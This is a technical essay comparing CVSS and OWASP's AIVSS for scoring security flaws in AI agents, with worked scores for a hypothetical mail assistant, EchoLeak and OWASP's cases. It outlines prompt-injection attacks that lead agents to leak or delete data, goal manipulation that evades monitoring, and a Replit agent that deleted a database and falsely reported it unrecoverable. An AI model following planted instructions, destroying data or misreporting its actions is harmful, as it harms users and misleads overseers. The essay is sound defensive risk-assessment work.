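FIRST leaves the cost of a breach, the number of customers affected, and threats to life or property outside CVSS. That is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, since a vendor can't know what its customers keep on their machines. It works less well for agents because some tools exist to move money or operate equipment. A payment tool that sends a fraudulent $50 and one that sends a fraudulent $5 million may get the same integrity rating, because the metric concerns the trustworthiness of the records and doesn't account for the amount.

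Harm to third parties is also missing from the ratings. If the contracts leak, the supplier named in them may lose more than the worker's employer. Version 4.0 rates harm to other systems separately, but it doesn't record whose interests are harmed.

When CVSS version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had complained for years that CVSS scores were misleading in their fields. FIRST responded with an extensions framework, which lets an industry add its own metrics alongside the official ones. People who deploy agents could use it to record whether a tool's actions are reversible, which the base metrics don't measure.

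Version 4.0 has supplemental metrics that cover some of this ground. The four most relevant to agents are:

| Metric | What it records | Possible answers | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Whether services come back after an attack | Automatic, User, Irrecoverable | No service stops, so the lost files don't count |
| Safety | Whether people could foreseeably be injured | Present, Negligible | Negligible in an ordinary office |
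| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate the attack across many targets | Yes, No | Depends on how reliably the model obeys |
| Value Density | How much an attacker controls after one success | Diffuse, Concentrated | Diffuse for one mailbox |

CVSS has no metric for whether damage can be reversed. Despite its name, Recovery doesn't fill this gap, because FIRST defines it by the performance and availability of services. If an assistant permanently deletes every file on a drive, the drive's service is still running, so Recovery doesn't capture the loss.

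FIRST takes the injury categories for Safety from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems. Safety is rated Present if at least one person could suffer a major injury, and Negligible if the worst outcome is minor injuries.

The Automatable metric is Yes only if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. An attacker can easily automate preparing an email and sending it to ten thousand assistants. Whether exploitation is reliable depends on how often the model follows the request planted in the email, and FIRST doesn't define what success rate counts as reliable.

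Value Density is the CVSS metric that comes closest to distinguishing one secret from a million records. FIRST gives an email client as an example of Diffuse and a central email server as an example of Concentrated. The mail assistant would move from Diffuse to Concentrated if an administrator gave it access to every mailbox in the company.

None of these metrics changes the score. FIRST lets each organisation decide how much weight to give them, so a team could require extra approval for any tool marked Concentrated. But a team that sorts its tools by score alone will miss these metrics.

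### Requirements that do change the score

CVSS has three environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the score according to how much it depends on each kind of protection: the confidentiality requirement (CR), the integrity requirement (IR) and the availability requirement (AR). FIRST defines High as meaning that losing that protection is likely to have a catastrophic effect on the organisation or people associated with it, Medium a serious effect and Low a limited one.

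In version 3.1, the calculator multiplies the weight of each impact by 1.5 for a High requirement, 1 for Medium and 0.5 for Low. For read_mail, a High confidentiality requirement, which a law firm might set, raises the weight from 0.56 to 0.84 and the score from 7.5 to 9.3. A Low requirement, which a garden centre might set, lowers the score to 5.7.

The adjustment can't distinguish between tools at the top of the scale. FIRST caps the adjusted sub-score at 0.915, and three High impacts already produce 0.9148 without any adjustment. The score for run_command therefore stays at 9.8 even if the company depends heavily on the server, although three Low requirements would lower it to 8.0.

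Version 4.0 treats an unset requirement as High, so these metrics can only lower a score, and may lower it very little. If confidentiality and integrity are both rated High, as they are for the full mail assistant, the flaw stays in the most severe group for that kind of harm unless the organisation lowers both requirements.

Organisations can also replace the base answers with ones that reflect their own defences. If the company keeps good backups of the drive, it can change the integrity answer for delete_file from High to Low, which lowers the version 3.1 score from 7.5 to 5.3. Lowering the integrity requirement for the whole drive would give a similar score (5.7), but it is the worse choice because it would also apply to any tool that edits files, and backups offer much less protection against an unnoticed change to a contract.

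Physical injury can also affect the score, but only through the environmental metrics of version 4.0. If a flaw could foreseeably injure someone, the organisation that runs the system can rate the effect on another system's integrity or availability as Safety, a value FIRST ranks above High. For an agent that controls a hospital's infusion pumps, the hospital's Safety entry could raise the score, but the vendor's supplemental Safety rating would not affect it.

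FIRST strongly recommends that organisations use the environmental metrics. There is a good case for requiring these metrics when scoring an agent's permissions, because the organisation that assigns the score usually chose the permissions and knows what data they give access to.

### Deletions that someone can undo

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) includes recovery in its definition of impact. It assesses twelve risks in each of four protocols: MCP, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). The last three mainly govern how agents communicate with each other.

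Anbiaee and colleagues rate likelihood and impact as Low (1), Medium (2) or High (3) and multiply them. A product of 1 or 2 is a Low risk, 3 or 4 is Medium, and 6 or 9 is High. They base the ratings on their own judgement and the design of the protocols, because there are few public deployments and little incident data.

The impact criteria cover both the loss itself and its consequences for the organisation. Low impact includes minor incidents that a rollback or patch fixes immediately. Medium impact includes "reversible state or configuration changes" and disruption from which a system can recover without a redesign. High impact includes the execution of unauthorised tasks, large-scale data theft and large-scale financial or operational damage. The High criteria don't mention irreversibility, so rating a permanent deletion as High is an inference from the scale of the damage.

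Three versions of delete_file show how the two schemes differ. Each can delete any file on the drive. The first moves files to a bin, and the worker can restore them immediately. The second deletes files, but the company can restore them from last night's backup. The third deletes files permanently. Anyone can email the assistant, so likelihood is High.

| Deletion | CVSS 3.1 base score | CVSS 3.1 with the company's defences | Impact (Anbiaee and colleagues) | Risk (Anbiaee and colleagues) |
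|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored at once from a bin | 7.5 | 5.3 | Low | 3, Medium |
| Restored from last night's backup | 7.5 | 5.3 | Medium | 6, High |
| Permanent | 7.5 | 7.5 | High | 9, High |

All three deletions get the same base score because FIRST's definition of High integrity impact depends only on whether the attacker can modify any file. Adding a recycle bin doesn't lower the score until someone fills in the environmental metrics. Anbiaee and colleagues' impact ratings differ for all three, but multiplying impact by likelihood puts the second and third in the same risk band. If likelihood were Medium, the products would be 2, 4 and 6, and each deletion would fall in a different band.

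The Low rating for the first deletion is debatable, because moving a file to a bin is also a reversible change of state, which the criteria list under Medium. On that reading, all three deletions would be High risks, and using the bin would again not lower the risk rating.

Recovery helps less with leaks than with deletions, because a company can restore a deleted contract but can't make a stranger forget a leaked one. Anbiaee and colleagues therefore apply their recovery criteria to integrity and availability, and grade leaks mainly by how much data is leaked. Even for deletions, a recycle bin or backup helps only if someone notices the loss in time and knows that recovery is possible. A Replit user who believed the agent's false report about the deleted database might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

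## Scope: when harm leaves the system that was compromised

The mail assistant's scores so far assume that all the harm stays within one system. That may be wrong, because the assistant, the mailbox and the shared drive can run on different machines owned by different companies. In CVSS 3.1, deciding that the harm has spread to another system can raise a score by more than a point, even if no other answer changes.

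### Scope change in version 3.1

Version 3 of CVSS introduced a base metric called Scope to cover harm that spreads beyond the compromised system. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, gave as examples a flaw in a web server that harms visitors' browsers and a flaw that lets a program break out of its sandbox.

Scope has two values, Unchanged and Changed. The definition, which CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* reproduces, depends on the term "security authority", meaning whatever decides who may access what, such as an operating system or a database with its own user accounts. Everything under one authority forms a single security scope. Scope is Changed when a flaw in a component under one authority affects a component under another.

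The calculator uses a different impact formula for each value. Both formulas in NIST's equations start from ISS, the impact sub-score that combines the three impact ratings. If scope is unchanged, the calculator simply multiplies ISS by 6.42, as before. If scope has changed, it uses a longer formula:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

The calculator then adds exploitability. If scope has changed, it also multiplies the total by 1.08. It caps the result at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. For a prompt injection that only causes a High loss of confidentiality, by the easiest attack route, the steps are:

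| Step | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 3.595 | 3.993 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Total | 7.482 | 7.880 |
| Total after the 1.08 multiplier | Does not apply | 8.510 |
| Score | 7.5 | 8.6 |

Most of the increase comes from the multiplier. The term raised to the fifteenth power subtracts only 0.0003 here, and it has little effect until ISS is close to its maximum. With three High impacts it subtracts 0.61, but the total still exceeds 10, so a scope change raises the run_command tool's score from 9.8 to the maximum of 10.0. A scope change also reduces how much the score drops when an attacker needs an account. The weight for an ordinary account rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and for an administrator's account from 0.27 to 0.50.

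NIST (2022) acknowledged that the equation has unintuitive features that the specification doesn't justify, and tested it against the opinions of CVSS's maintainers. The draft of that study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, reports that the scores differed from the maintainers' opinions by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The choice between Unchanged and Changed moves the score in the table by 1.1 points, so an analyst's view of where one system ends matters more than any oddity in the equation.

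### Separate ratings in version 4.0

Analysts found Scope hard to score consistently. According to FIRST's *User Guide*, FIRST rewrote its explanation of the metric for version 3.1 to make it clearer. Version 4.0 dropped the metric. Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023) attributes this to a lack of clarity about how to use Scope, which led to inconsistent scoring across vendors. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* describes Scope as interesting in concept but confusing and hard to measure in regular use.

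Scope also lost information because version 3.1 allowed only one set of impact ratings, even after a scope change. Analysts were supposed to rate whichever component was harmed more, so a flaw that severely damaged two systems could get the same score as one that severely damaged only the second.

In CVSS version 4.0, the analyst rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and once for any subsequent systems (SC, SI and SA). FIRST defines the vulnerable system as the thing that has the flaw. A subsequent system can be another application, an operating system or a device, and FIRST also counts human safety as one.

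These six ratings do not go into an impact formula. The calculator sorts the answers into six classes, which FIRST calls equivalence sets, and gives each class a level, with 0 the most severe:

| Class | What it combines | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | Attack vector, privileges required, user interaction | 3 |
| EQ2 | Attack complexity, attack requirements | 2 |
| EQ3 | Impact on the vulnerable system | 3 |
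| EQ4 | Impact on subsequent systems | 3 |
| EQ5 | Whether attackers have exploit code or are using it | 3 |
| EQ6 | Whether a High impact on the vulnerable system coincides with a High requirement | 2 |

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ3* puts the third class at level 0 if VC and VI are both High, at level 1 if they are not both High but at least one of the three impacts is High, and at level 2 if none is. The six levels form a code that CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* calls a MacroVector. The calculator looks up this code in a table of scores, then subtracts a small amount if the answers are milder than the worst ones that share the code.

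Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 324 codes, but 54 are impossible because EQ6 can't be at its most severe level when the vulnerable system has no High impact. FIRST asked experts to compare the remaining 270 groups.

### Where an agent ends

Separate ratings still require the analyst to decide which system is the vulnerable one. This can be difficult even for ordinary server software. In a forum thread, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki software XWiki said that under version 3 they had treated scope as Unchanged when a flaw exposed only data inside XWiki, and as Changed when it exposed other data on the server. FIRST's worked examples for version 4.0 didn't settle how to apply this distinction. For Spring4Shell, which is similar to a flaw that lets an attacker run code through XWiki, FIRST treated the whole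 web server as one system and found no subsequent impact. For a flaw that plants a script in a web page, FIRST counted the visitor's browser as a subsequent system.

An analyst scoring an agent can draw the boundary of the compromised system in at least four places. The narrowest boundary is around the model. However, a prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, and the model isn't a security authority because it enforces no access rules. Every leaked message and deleted file would also fall outside this boundary, so Scope would be Changed for nearly every attack on every agent, and the metric would no longer help analysts compare attacks.

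A boundary around the agent program is easier to justify, because MCP leaves access control to the servers. If another company runs the shared drive and checks the worker's credentials itself, the drive has its own security authority, so harm to it counts as harm to another system.

But the drive is working correctly when it accepts the worker's credentials and lets the assistant delete a file. On this view, the stranger has taken over part of the worker's account, and everything the account can access belongs to the compromised system. The widest boundary includes every service the agent's credentials can access. For an IT agent with administrator access to fifty services, all fifty would count as one system, and only outsiders such as customers could suffer subsequent harm.

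None of these boundaries captures the GitHub attack that Shen and colleagues describe, in which text in a public repository led a developer's assistant to leak private ones. GitHub controls access to both kinds of repository, so the leak took place within a single authority. The developer cared about the boundary between public and private data, and the assistant was allowed to read both. Shen and colleagues write that "the agent itself acted as the privileged execution engine". An analyst could still record a scope change because the assistant and GitHub are separate systems, but they would record the same change if the assistant had leaked only public files.

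The choice of boundary changes the mail assistant's score considerably. Suppose again that a stranger uses all four tools to steal mail and files and then destroy the files, which makes the losses of confidentiality and integrity High. With the easiest attack route, the scores are:

| Boundary of the vulnerable system | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's account, including the mailbox and drive | 9.1 | 9.3 |
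| The assistant program, with the mailbox and drive outside it | 10.0 | 7.8 |

Narrowing the boundary of the vulnerable system raises the version 3.1 score and lowers the version 4.0 score. In version 3.1, the same harm scores higher when it crosses a boundary. In version 4.0, two of the six classes, EQ3 and EQ6, measure harm only to the vulnerable system. Moving the harm outside that system makes both less severe and only EQ4 more severe. The six-digit class code changes from 000200 to 002101, and the rating drops from Critical to High.

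The 7.8 score is based on the assumption that the assistant itself is unharmed because its code and settings are intact. An analyst might object that a stranger who can direct the assistant has seriously damaged its integrity. Rating VI High as well would bring the score back above 9. Rating the mailbox and drive as part of both systems would give 9.9, but would count the same loss twice.

The account seems the better boundary for a company scoring its own agents, because it matches what an attacker gains and the score doesn't change if the company moves its drive to another supplier. A team comparing agents needs to use the same boundary for all of them and write it beside each score, because the vector string doesn't record it.

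### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's documents and messages. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could use the flaw to extract chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, without any action by the user. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it in a real attack.

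The researchers who found EchoLeak called it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that a language model leaks privileged internal data that the user never intended to release. Their term has nothing to do with the CVSS metric, but Scope is one of the metrics on which the published scores differ. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a vector from Microsoft and another from NVD:

| Metric or result | Microsoft | NVD |
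|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Exploitability sub-score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact sub-score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |

Both vectors describe a low-complexity network attack that requires no account or user interaction. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates NVD's analysis to 10 July, a month after Microsoft's.

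The gap of 1.8 points comes from two metrics. NVD's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only its answer on Scope, and 8.2 if it had changed only its answer on integrity. Scope therefore accounts for 1.1 points and integrity for 0.7, whichever is changed first. The flaw reaches the Critical band only with both of Microsoft's answers.

The record includes no reason for either choice of Scope, though each fits one of the boundaries above. An analyst who sees Microsoft 365 as one product with a single set of access controls would choose Unchanged, while one who sees Copilot as a separate component that exposed SharePoint's data would choose Changed. Both choices are reasonable, but a company that repairs Critical flaws first would treat EchoLeak differently depending on which score it used.

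The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also assessed EchoLeak, using categories instead of a 0 to 10 score. According to GCVE, CISA recorded the technical impact as "total" and the attack as one that attackers can automate. The assessment has no entry for whether the harm crossed a boundary.

Two later Copilot information leaks also received different Scope values. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) covers a leak in Copilot's Business Chat, published in August, with Scope Unchanged and a score of 7.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers another Copilot leak, published in October, with Scope Changed and a score of 9.3. The vectors have the same format as Microsoft's for EchoLeak and are probably Microsoft's own. The flaws may differ in ways that the brief public descriptions leave out, so the different values don't prove that Microsoft was inconsistent.

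Another problem with the August record is that its vector lists integrity as None, while the field below lists it as Low. The temporal score, which adjusts the base score for the lack of exploit code and the available fix, is 7.1. The formula gives that result for a base score of 8.2, which would be correct if integrity were Low. The record seems to combine two different ratings of the same flaw.

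### Rating everything an agent can reach

OWASP requires CVSS version 4.0 scores, not version 3.1, as the input to AIVSS. It considers the subsequent-system ratings especially important for agents, because a compromised agent often passes harm on to other agents and services. It advises analysts to rate subsequent impact by "the full scope of systems the compromised agent can reach", whether through tools, tasks it hands to other agents, or messages between agents.

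OWASP's advice would correct the common mistake of scoring an agent as though it were only a chat window. But it conflicts with the base score, which FIRST intends to be independent of any particular deployment. A vendor that sells the mail assistant can't know whether a customer will connect it to a payroll system, but the customer can enter its own values for SC, SI and SA among the environmental metrics. The advice therefore suits the organisation that runs the agent better than the vendor.

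Analysts overstate harm if they treat everything an agent can reach as fully compromised. An agent with read-only access to payroll can leak salaries but can't alter them, so subsequent system confidentiality (SC) may be High while subsequent system integrity (SI) should be None. A mail assistant can send a message to anyone with an address, and some of those people have assistants of their own that will read it. The analyst has to stop somewhere along that chain, and FIRST's rule against counting outcomes that the analyst isn't confident of is a suitable limit.

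OWASP's own worked examples do not always follow its advice:

| Scenario | What OWASP treats as the vulnerable system | What OWASP treats as subsequent | CVSS 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent runs an attacker's code and infects internal systems | The agent's host | Internal development tools, rated High | 9.4 |
| An agent uses administrator credentials left over from an earlier session | The agent and the system it administers | Nothing | 8.7 |
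| A crafted message passes through one agent and crashes others | The first agent | The later agents, rated High for integrity and availability | 7.1 |
| An attacker takes over an agent that directs other agents | The directing agent | All the agents it directs, rated High | 9.4 |
| An agent at a water plant acts on false data | The agent and the plant | Nothing | 6.9 |

An agent can have authority over a system it administers or over other agents it directs. OWASP treats the administered system as part of the compromised system, but treats the directed agents as subsequent systems. If it had also treated the administered system as subsequent, with three High impacts, the leftover credentials would have scored 9.4, in the Critical band.

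### A city without water

In the water plant example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to an agent that controls the plant. The agent shuts down the city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. OWASP rates VI and VA High but SC, SI and SA None. The base score is 6.9 (Medium).

The rating is defensible if the agent, pumps and dosing equipment form a single control system. OWASP rates VA High because of the shutdown, so the vector already includes the loss of supply, and rating the pumps again as a subsequent system would count that loss twice. FIRST set a precedent for a boundary this wide when it treated the whole web server as one system in its Spring4Shell example. SC should be None wherever the boundary is drawn, because nobody stole any data.

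The defence doesn't fit the rest of OWASP's document. The agent operates the pumps through its tools, so the pumps should count as subsequent systems under OWASP's rule about reach. OWASP also gives the agent the maximum value for the trait of working with other agents, because it "coordinates with downstream physical infrastructure systems". It is hard to see why OWASP then treats that infrastructure as part of the agent's own system when it rates the harm.

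Even if the plant is one system, the city is outside it. Hospital equipment needs water, fire crews depend on hydrants, and FIRST explicitly allows human safety to count as a subsequent system. OWASP's scenario includes the loss of supply but doesn't mention injuries, so an analyst might hesitate to assume any. However, the base score is meant to reflect a reasonable worst case, and for a city without water, that surely includes harm outside the plant.

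Rating SI and SA High, with everything else unchanged, would raise the score from 6.9 to 8.3. If the plant's operator also used the environmental metrics to record a danger to people, the score would be above 9. Even with the None ratings, OWASP's final AIVSS score for the example is 9.2, which is in the Critical band. But the increase from 6.9 comes from the agent's traits, such as its autonomy and its tools, and not from the effect on the city. If the same malware could shut down an agent with the same traits that ran an ornamental fountain, the score would also be 9.2.

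## How OWASP's AIVSS turns a CVSS score into an agent score

AIVSS starts with the CVSS score of one vulnerability and adds points for ten traits of the agent. In the water plant example, these points raised the score from 6.9 (Medium) to 9.2 (Critical). The calculation is short enough that you can work out by hand how much each input affects the score.

### From version 0.5 to version 0.8

OWASP released version 0.5 of AIVSS on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, project lead Ken Huang presented it as an initial release and a call for contributions. A proposal-stage project of the same name, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, instead combines base, AI-specific and impact metrics with weights of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

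OWASP planned in the version 0.5 document to go straight to version 1.0, but after more than 1,000 public comments it published version 0.8, with a new formula, in March 2026. Version 1.0 does not appear to be out yet. OWASP is also drafting a companion method based on SSVC, which uses decision trees.

### The formula

Version 0.8 has four inputs: a CVSS 4.0 score, the sum of the ten factors, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The analyst combines them in two steps:

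AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added for the agent's traits. The first bracket is the difference between 10 and the CVSS score, and the factor sum determines how much of that difference is added. The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place and rates it using the same severity bands as CVSS.

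OWASP argues that an agent's abilities make an existing flaw more dangerous. Its example is a SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw exposes data in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Under the default settings, a factor sum of 5 is enough to raise the score from 8.0 to 9.0, the bottom of the Critical band.

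OWASP calls these abilities "force multipliers", but the formula adds points for them, and it adds the fewest to the flaws with the highest CVSS scores. If the abilities multiplied harm, those flaws would gain the most, which a scale that stops at 10 can't show.

### The ten factors

The analyst rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | What it covers | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | A person is always involved | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
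| Tools | Breadth and privilege of outside tools | No tools, or read-only tools | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or industrial controls |
| Language | Control through natural language | Structured inputs only | Language for questions and retrieval, not for actions | Prompts directly drive planning and tool calls |
| Context | Use of surroundings to decide | None | Narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive the agent's own decisions |
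| Non-determinism | Variation that can change outcomes | Fixed rules or a fixed random seed | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
| Opacity | How hard decisions are to trace | Full record | Partial logs | No way to trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | Memory | None | Lasts for one session | Lasts across sessions |
| Identity | Changes of role while running | One fixed account | Limited changes, such as one role per tool | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' systems freely |
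| Multi-agent | Work with other agents | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Changes to its own goals, tools or code | None | Its own prompts or settings only | Its tools or control flow, or code it writes and runs |

None of the ten factors covers whether the agent reads text from strangers. If the office worker's company limited the mail assistant to mail from colleagues, all ten ratings could stay the same, and only the CVSS score would fall.

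The factors also measure little about the model itself. Autonomy covers whether a person has to approve an action, not what the model tends to do when no approval is needed. Non-determinism is more closely related to the model's behaviour, but it measures only how much that behaviour varies. A model that follows every planted instruction varies less than one that follows half of them, so an analyst who applied the wording closely could give the more dangerous model the lower rating.

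### The threat multiplier and the mitigation factor

| Input | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | Attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability | 1.00 |
| Threat multiplier | A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists (default) | 0.97 |
| Threat multiplier | No known exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation factor | Defences are absent or ineffective (default) | 1.00 |
| Mitigation factor | Some defences exist, but they are incomplete, unreliable or untested | 0.83 |
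| Mitigation factor | Defences work, and the organisation has tested them and can enforce them | 0.67 |

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to the maximum because it sees almost no practical difference between a demonstrated attack on an agent and a real one. Prompt injections are usually written in ordinary language, so there is nothing to compile, and attackers can use their own AI systems to turn a published demonstration into a working exploit.

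That argument makes the 0.50 for unreported exploits look too low. If anyone can write a prompt injection in plain English, the absence of a published one offers little protection. OWASP suggested 0.91 in version 0.5. The category is also hard to apply to a permission. Attackers use prompt injection widely, but perhaps nobody has yet tried it on this mail assistant, so an analyst could defend any of the three values.

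By default, OWASP assumes the worst about mitigation because defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. The mitigation factor goes no lower than 0.67 because OWASP believes no defence can anticipate everything an agent might do. OWASP describes this minimum as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

### Tool misuse and goal manipulation

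OWASP works through ten cases, all with the default multipliers. Two of them show how differently the formula treats severe and mild flaws.

In the tool misuse case, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that anyone can reach over the internet. The agent has tools for writing and running code, and it uses them to infect the company's internal systems. In the goal manipulation case, an attacker gradually steers a long-running online assistant away from its original goal, without triggering any monitoring alerts, until it gives inaccurate answers.

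| Step | Tool misuse | Goal manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | 1 | 0 |
| Language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0.5 | 1 |
| Factor sum | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Distance to 10 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| AARS | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 |
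| AIVSS | 9.9, Critical | 7.1, High |

The first agent has more of the dangerous traits, but its score rises by half a point while the second agent's rises by five. The second agent goes from Low to High even though it has no tools that matter to the attack and the harm is limited to wrong answers.

The High rating also depends on a generous reading of the self-modification factor. OWASP gives the assistant a full point because it "updates its own goal state" as the attacker steers it. The rubric's general question mentions goals, but the full point is only for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or write and run code. A rating of 0.5 would lower the score to 6.7, and a rating of 0 would lower it to 6.3, both of which are Medium.

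The CVSS scores have a more serious problem. OWASP rates user interaction as Active in the goal manipulation case because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". Its 0.5 document gave a similar reason for tool misuse, and the 0.8 vector keeps the same rating. But the metric doesn't count the attacker's own interaction, so this is the same mistake Llama made with the jailbreaks.

If nobody other than the attacker has to do anything, the User Interaction metric should be set to None. The CVSS score for tool misuse then becomes 10.0, the maximum, so the ten factors cannot raise it. The CVSS score for goal manipulation becomes 6.3, and its AIVSS score becomes 8.6. The uplift for goal manipulation, OWASP's most striking example, would shrink from 5.0 points to 2.3.

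### What one factor is worth

With the default multipliers, a full factor adds 0.097 times the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

| CVSS score | One full factor adds | AIVSS with no factors | AIVSS with a sum of 5 | AIVSS with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 6.9 | 0.30 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 5.3 | 0.46 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| 2.1 | 0.77 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 |

If an agent has all ten traits in full, its score is 9.7 plus 0.03 times the CVSS score. That keeps every score between 9.7 and 10.0, so a trivial bug scores nearly the same as a complete takeover. The CVSS score matters more for agents with fewer traits. At a factor sum of 6.5, the lowest in OWASP's ten cases, each additional CVSS point raises the final score by 0.37.

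The formula also doesn't separate the agents with the broadest permissions, which already tie at the top of CVSS. An agent with the run_command tool has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 and can already get the full point for Tools, so its Tools rating can't rise if its owner connects it to more systems. The analyst can record the wider harm in the subsequent-system ratings, but those can push the CVSS score to 10.0, where the factors add nothing. OWASP tells teams to treat scores within one band as equivalent.

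At the other end of the scale, the formula can give a finding with no impact a score well above zero. CVSS gives search_drive 0.0 when the attacker is a colleague who can already read the drive. With a factor sum of 6.5, the AIVSS formula gives it 6.3. An analyst would presumably leave out such a finding, but OWASP's procedure has no step that excludes it.

All ten factors carry equal weight, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as the power to act in a critical system without approval. OWASP publishes a list of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, but the list doesn't change the calculation. OWASP lists self-modification among the three most important factors for supply chain attacks, but rates it 0 in the worked example for that risk.

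### Defences outweigh the ten factors

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigation therefore caps the score at 6.7 (Medium), and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3. An agent can be rated Critical only if the analyst judges its defences weak or absent.

Mitigation can lower an AIVSS score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". With strong defences, the tool misuse case would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4, and the water plant would score 6.1, below its CVSS score of 6.9.

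For severe flaws, the mitigation rating affects the score far more than the agent's traits do. In the tool misuse case, the ten factors together add half a point to the score, while the choice between weak and strong mitigation changes it by 3.3. OWASP sets demanding conditions for a strong rating, including tests of the defences and, where possible, a design that blocks the action if a control fails. But an organisation with a cut-off of 7.0 could approve any agent by claiming to meet those conditions, so it would need an independent check of that claim.

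It can also be unclear where to record a defence. Suppose the office worker's company requires approval for every message the mail assistant sends and every file it deletes. With all four tools, the assistant has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 if the analyst treats the worker's account as the compromised system. The analyst could record the approval step by lowering Autonomy from 1 to 0, which takes 0.07 off the AIVSS score, or by counting it as partial mitigation, which takes off about 1.6 points. The analyst might also change the CVSS answer on user interaction. The formula doesn't prevent an analyst from counting the same safeguard in all three places.

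### Tools that count twice and tools that count for nothing

An agent's tools affect its AIVSS score through both the CVSS score and the factor sum. Under OWASP's rule about reach, tools can raise the CVSS ratings for subsequent systems, and having broad tools adds up to one point to the factor sum. In the tool misuse case, the link to internal development systems raises the CVSS score, helps justify a 1 for Tools, and is also the reason given for a 1 for Multi-agent.

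The overlap usually has little effect on the final score, because wide reach tends to produce a high CVSS score, which leaves little room for the factors to raise it. But it can still change the severity band. The water plant's agent gets a full point for its control of pumps and dosing equipment, whose failure already gave the case its two High impact ratings. Without that point, the plant would score 8.9 and be rated High instead of Critical.

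Read-only tools score 0, so an agent that can read every patient record in a hospital gets the same Tools rating as an agent with no tools. This makes sense for deletions, since an agent that can only read can't destroy a file. It works less well for leaks, because read-only tools can supply two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, the private data and the untrusted content.

The CVSS part records a leak as a High loss of confidentiality, so the danger still affects the final score. But when two agents differ only in the sensitivity of the data they can read, the ten factors can't show which is more dangerous.

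### Ten cases, none below High

OWASP scored one case for each of its ten core risks:

| Risk | CVSS 4.0 score | Factor sum | AARS | AIVSS | Band before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Critical, Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | High, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 | High, Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | Critical, Critical |
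| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | High, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | Medium, High |
| Critical systems interaction (the water plant) | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | Medium, Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | Critical, Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | Medium, High |
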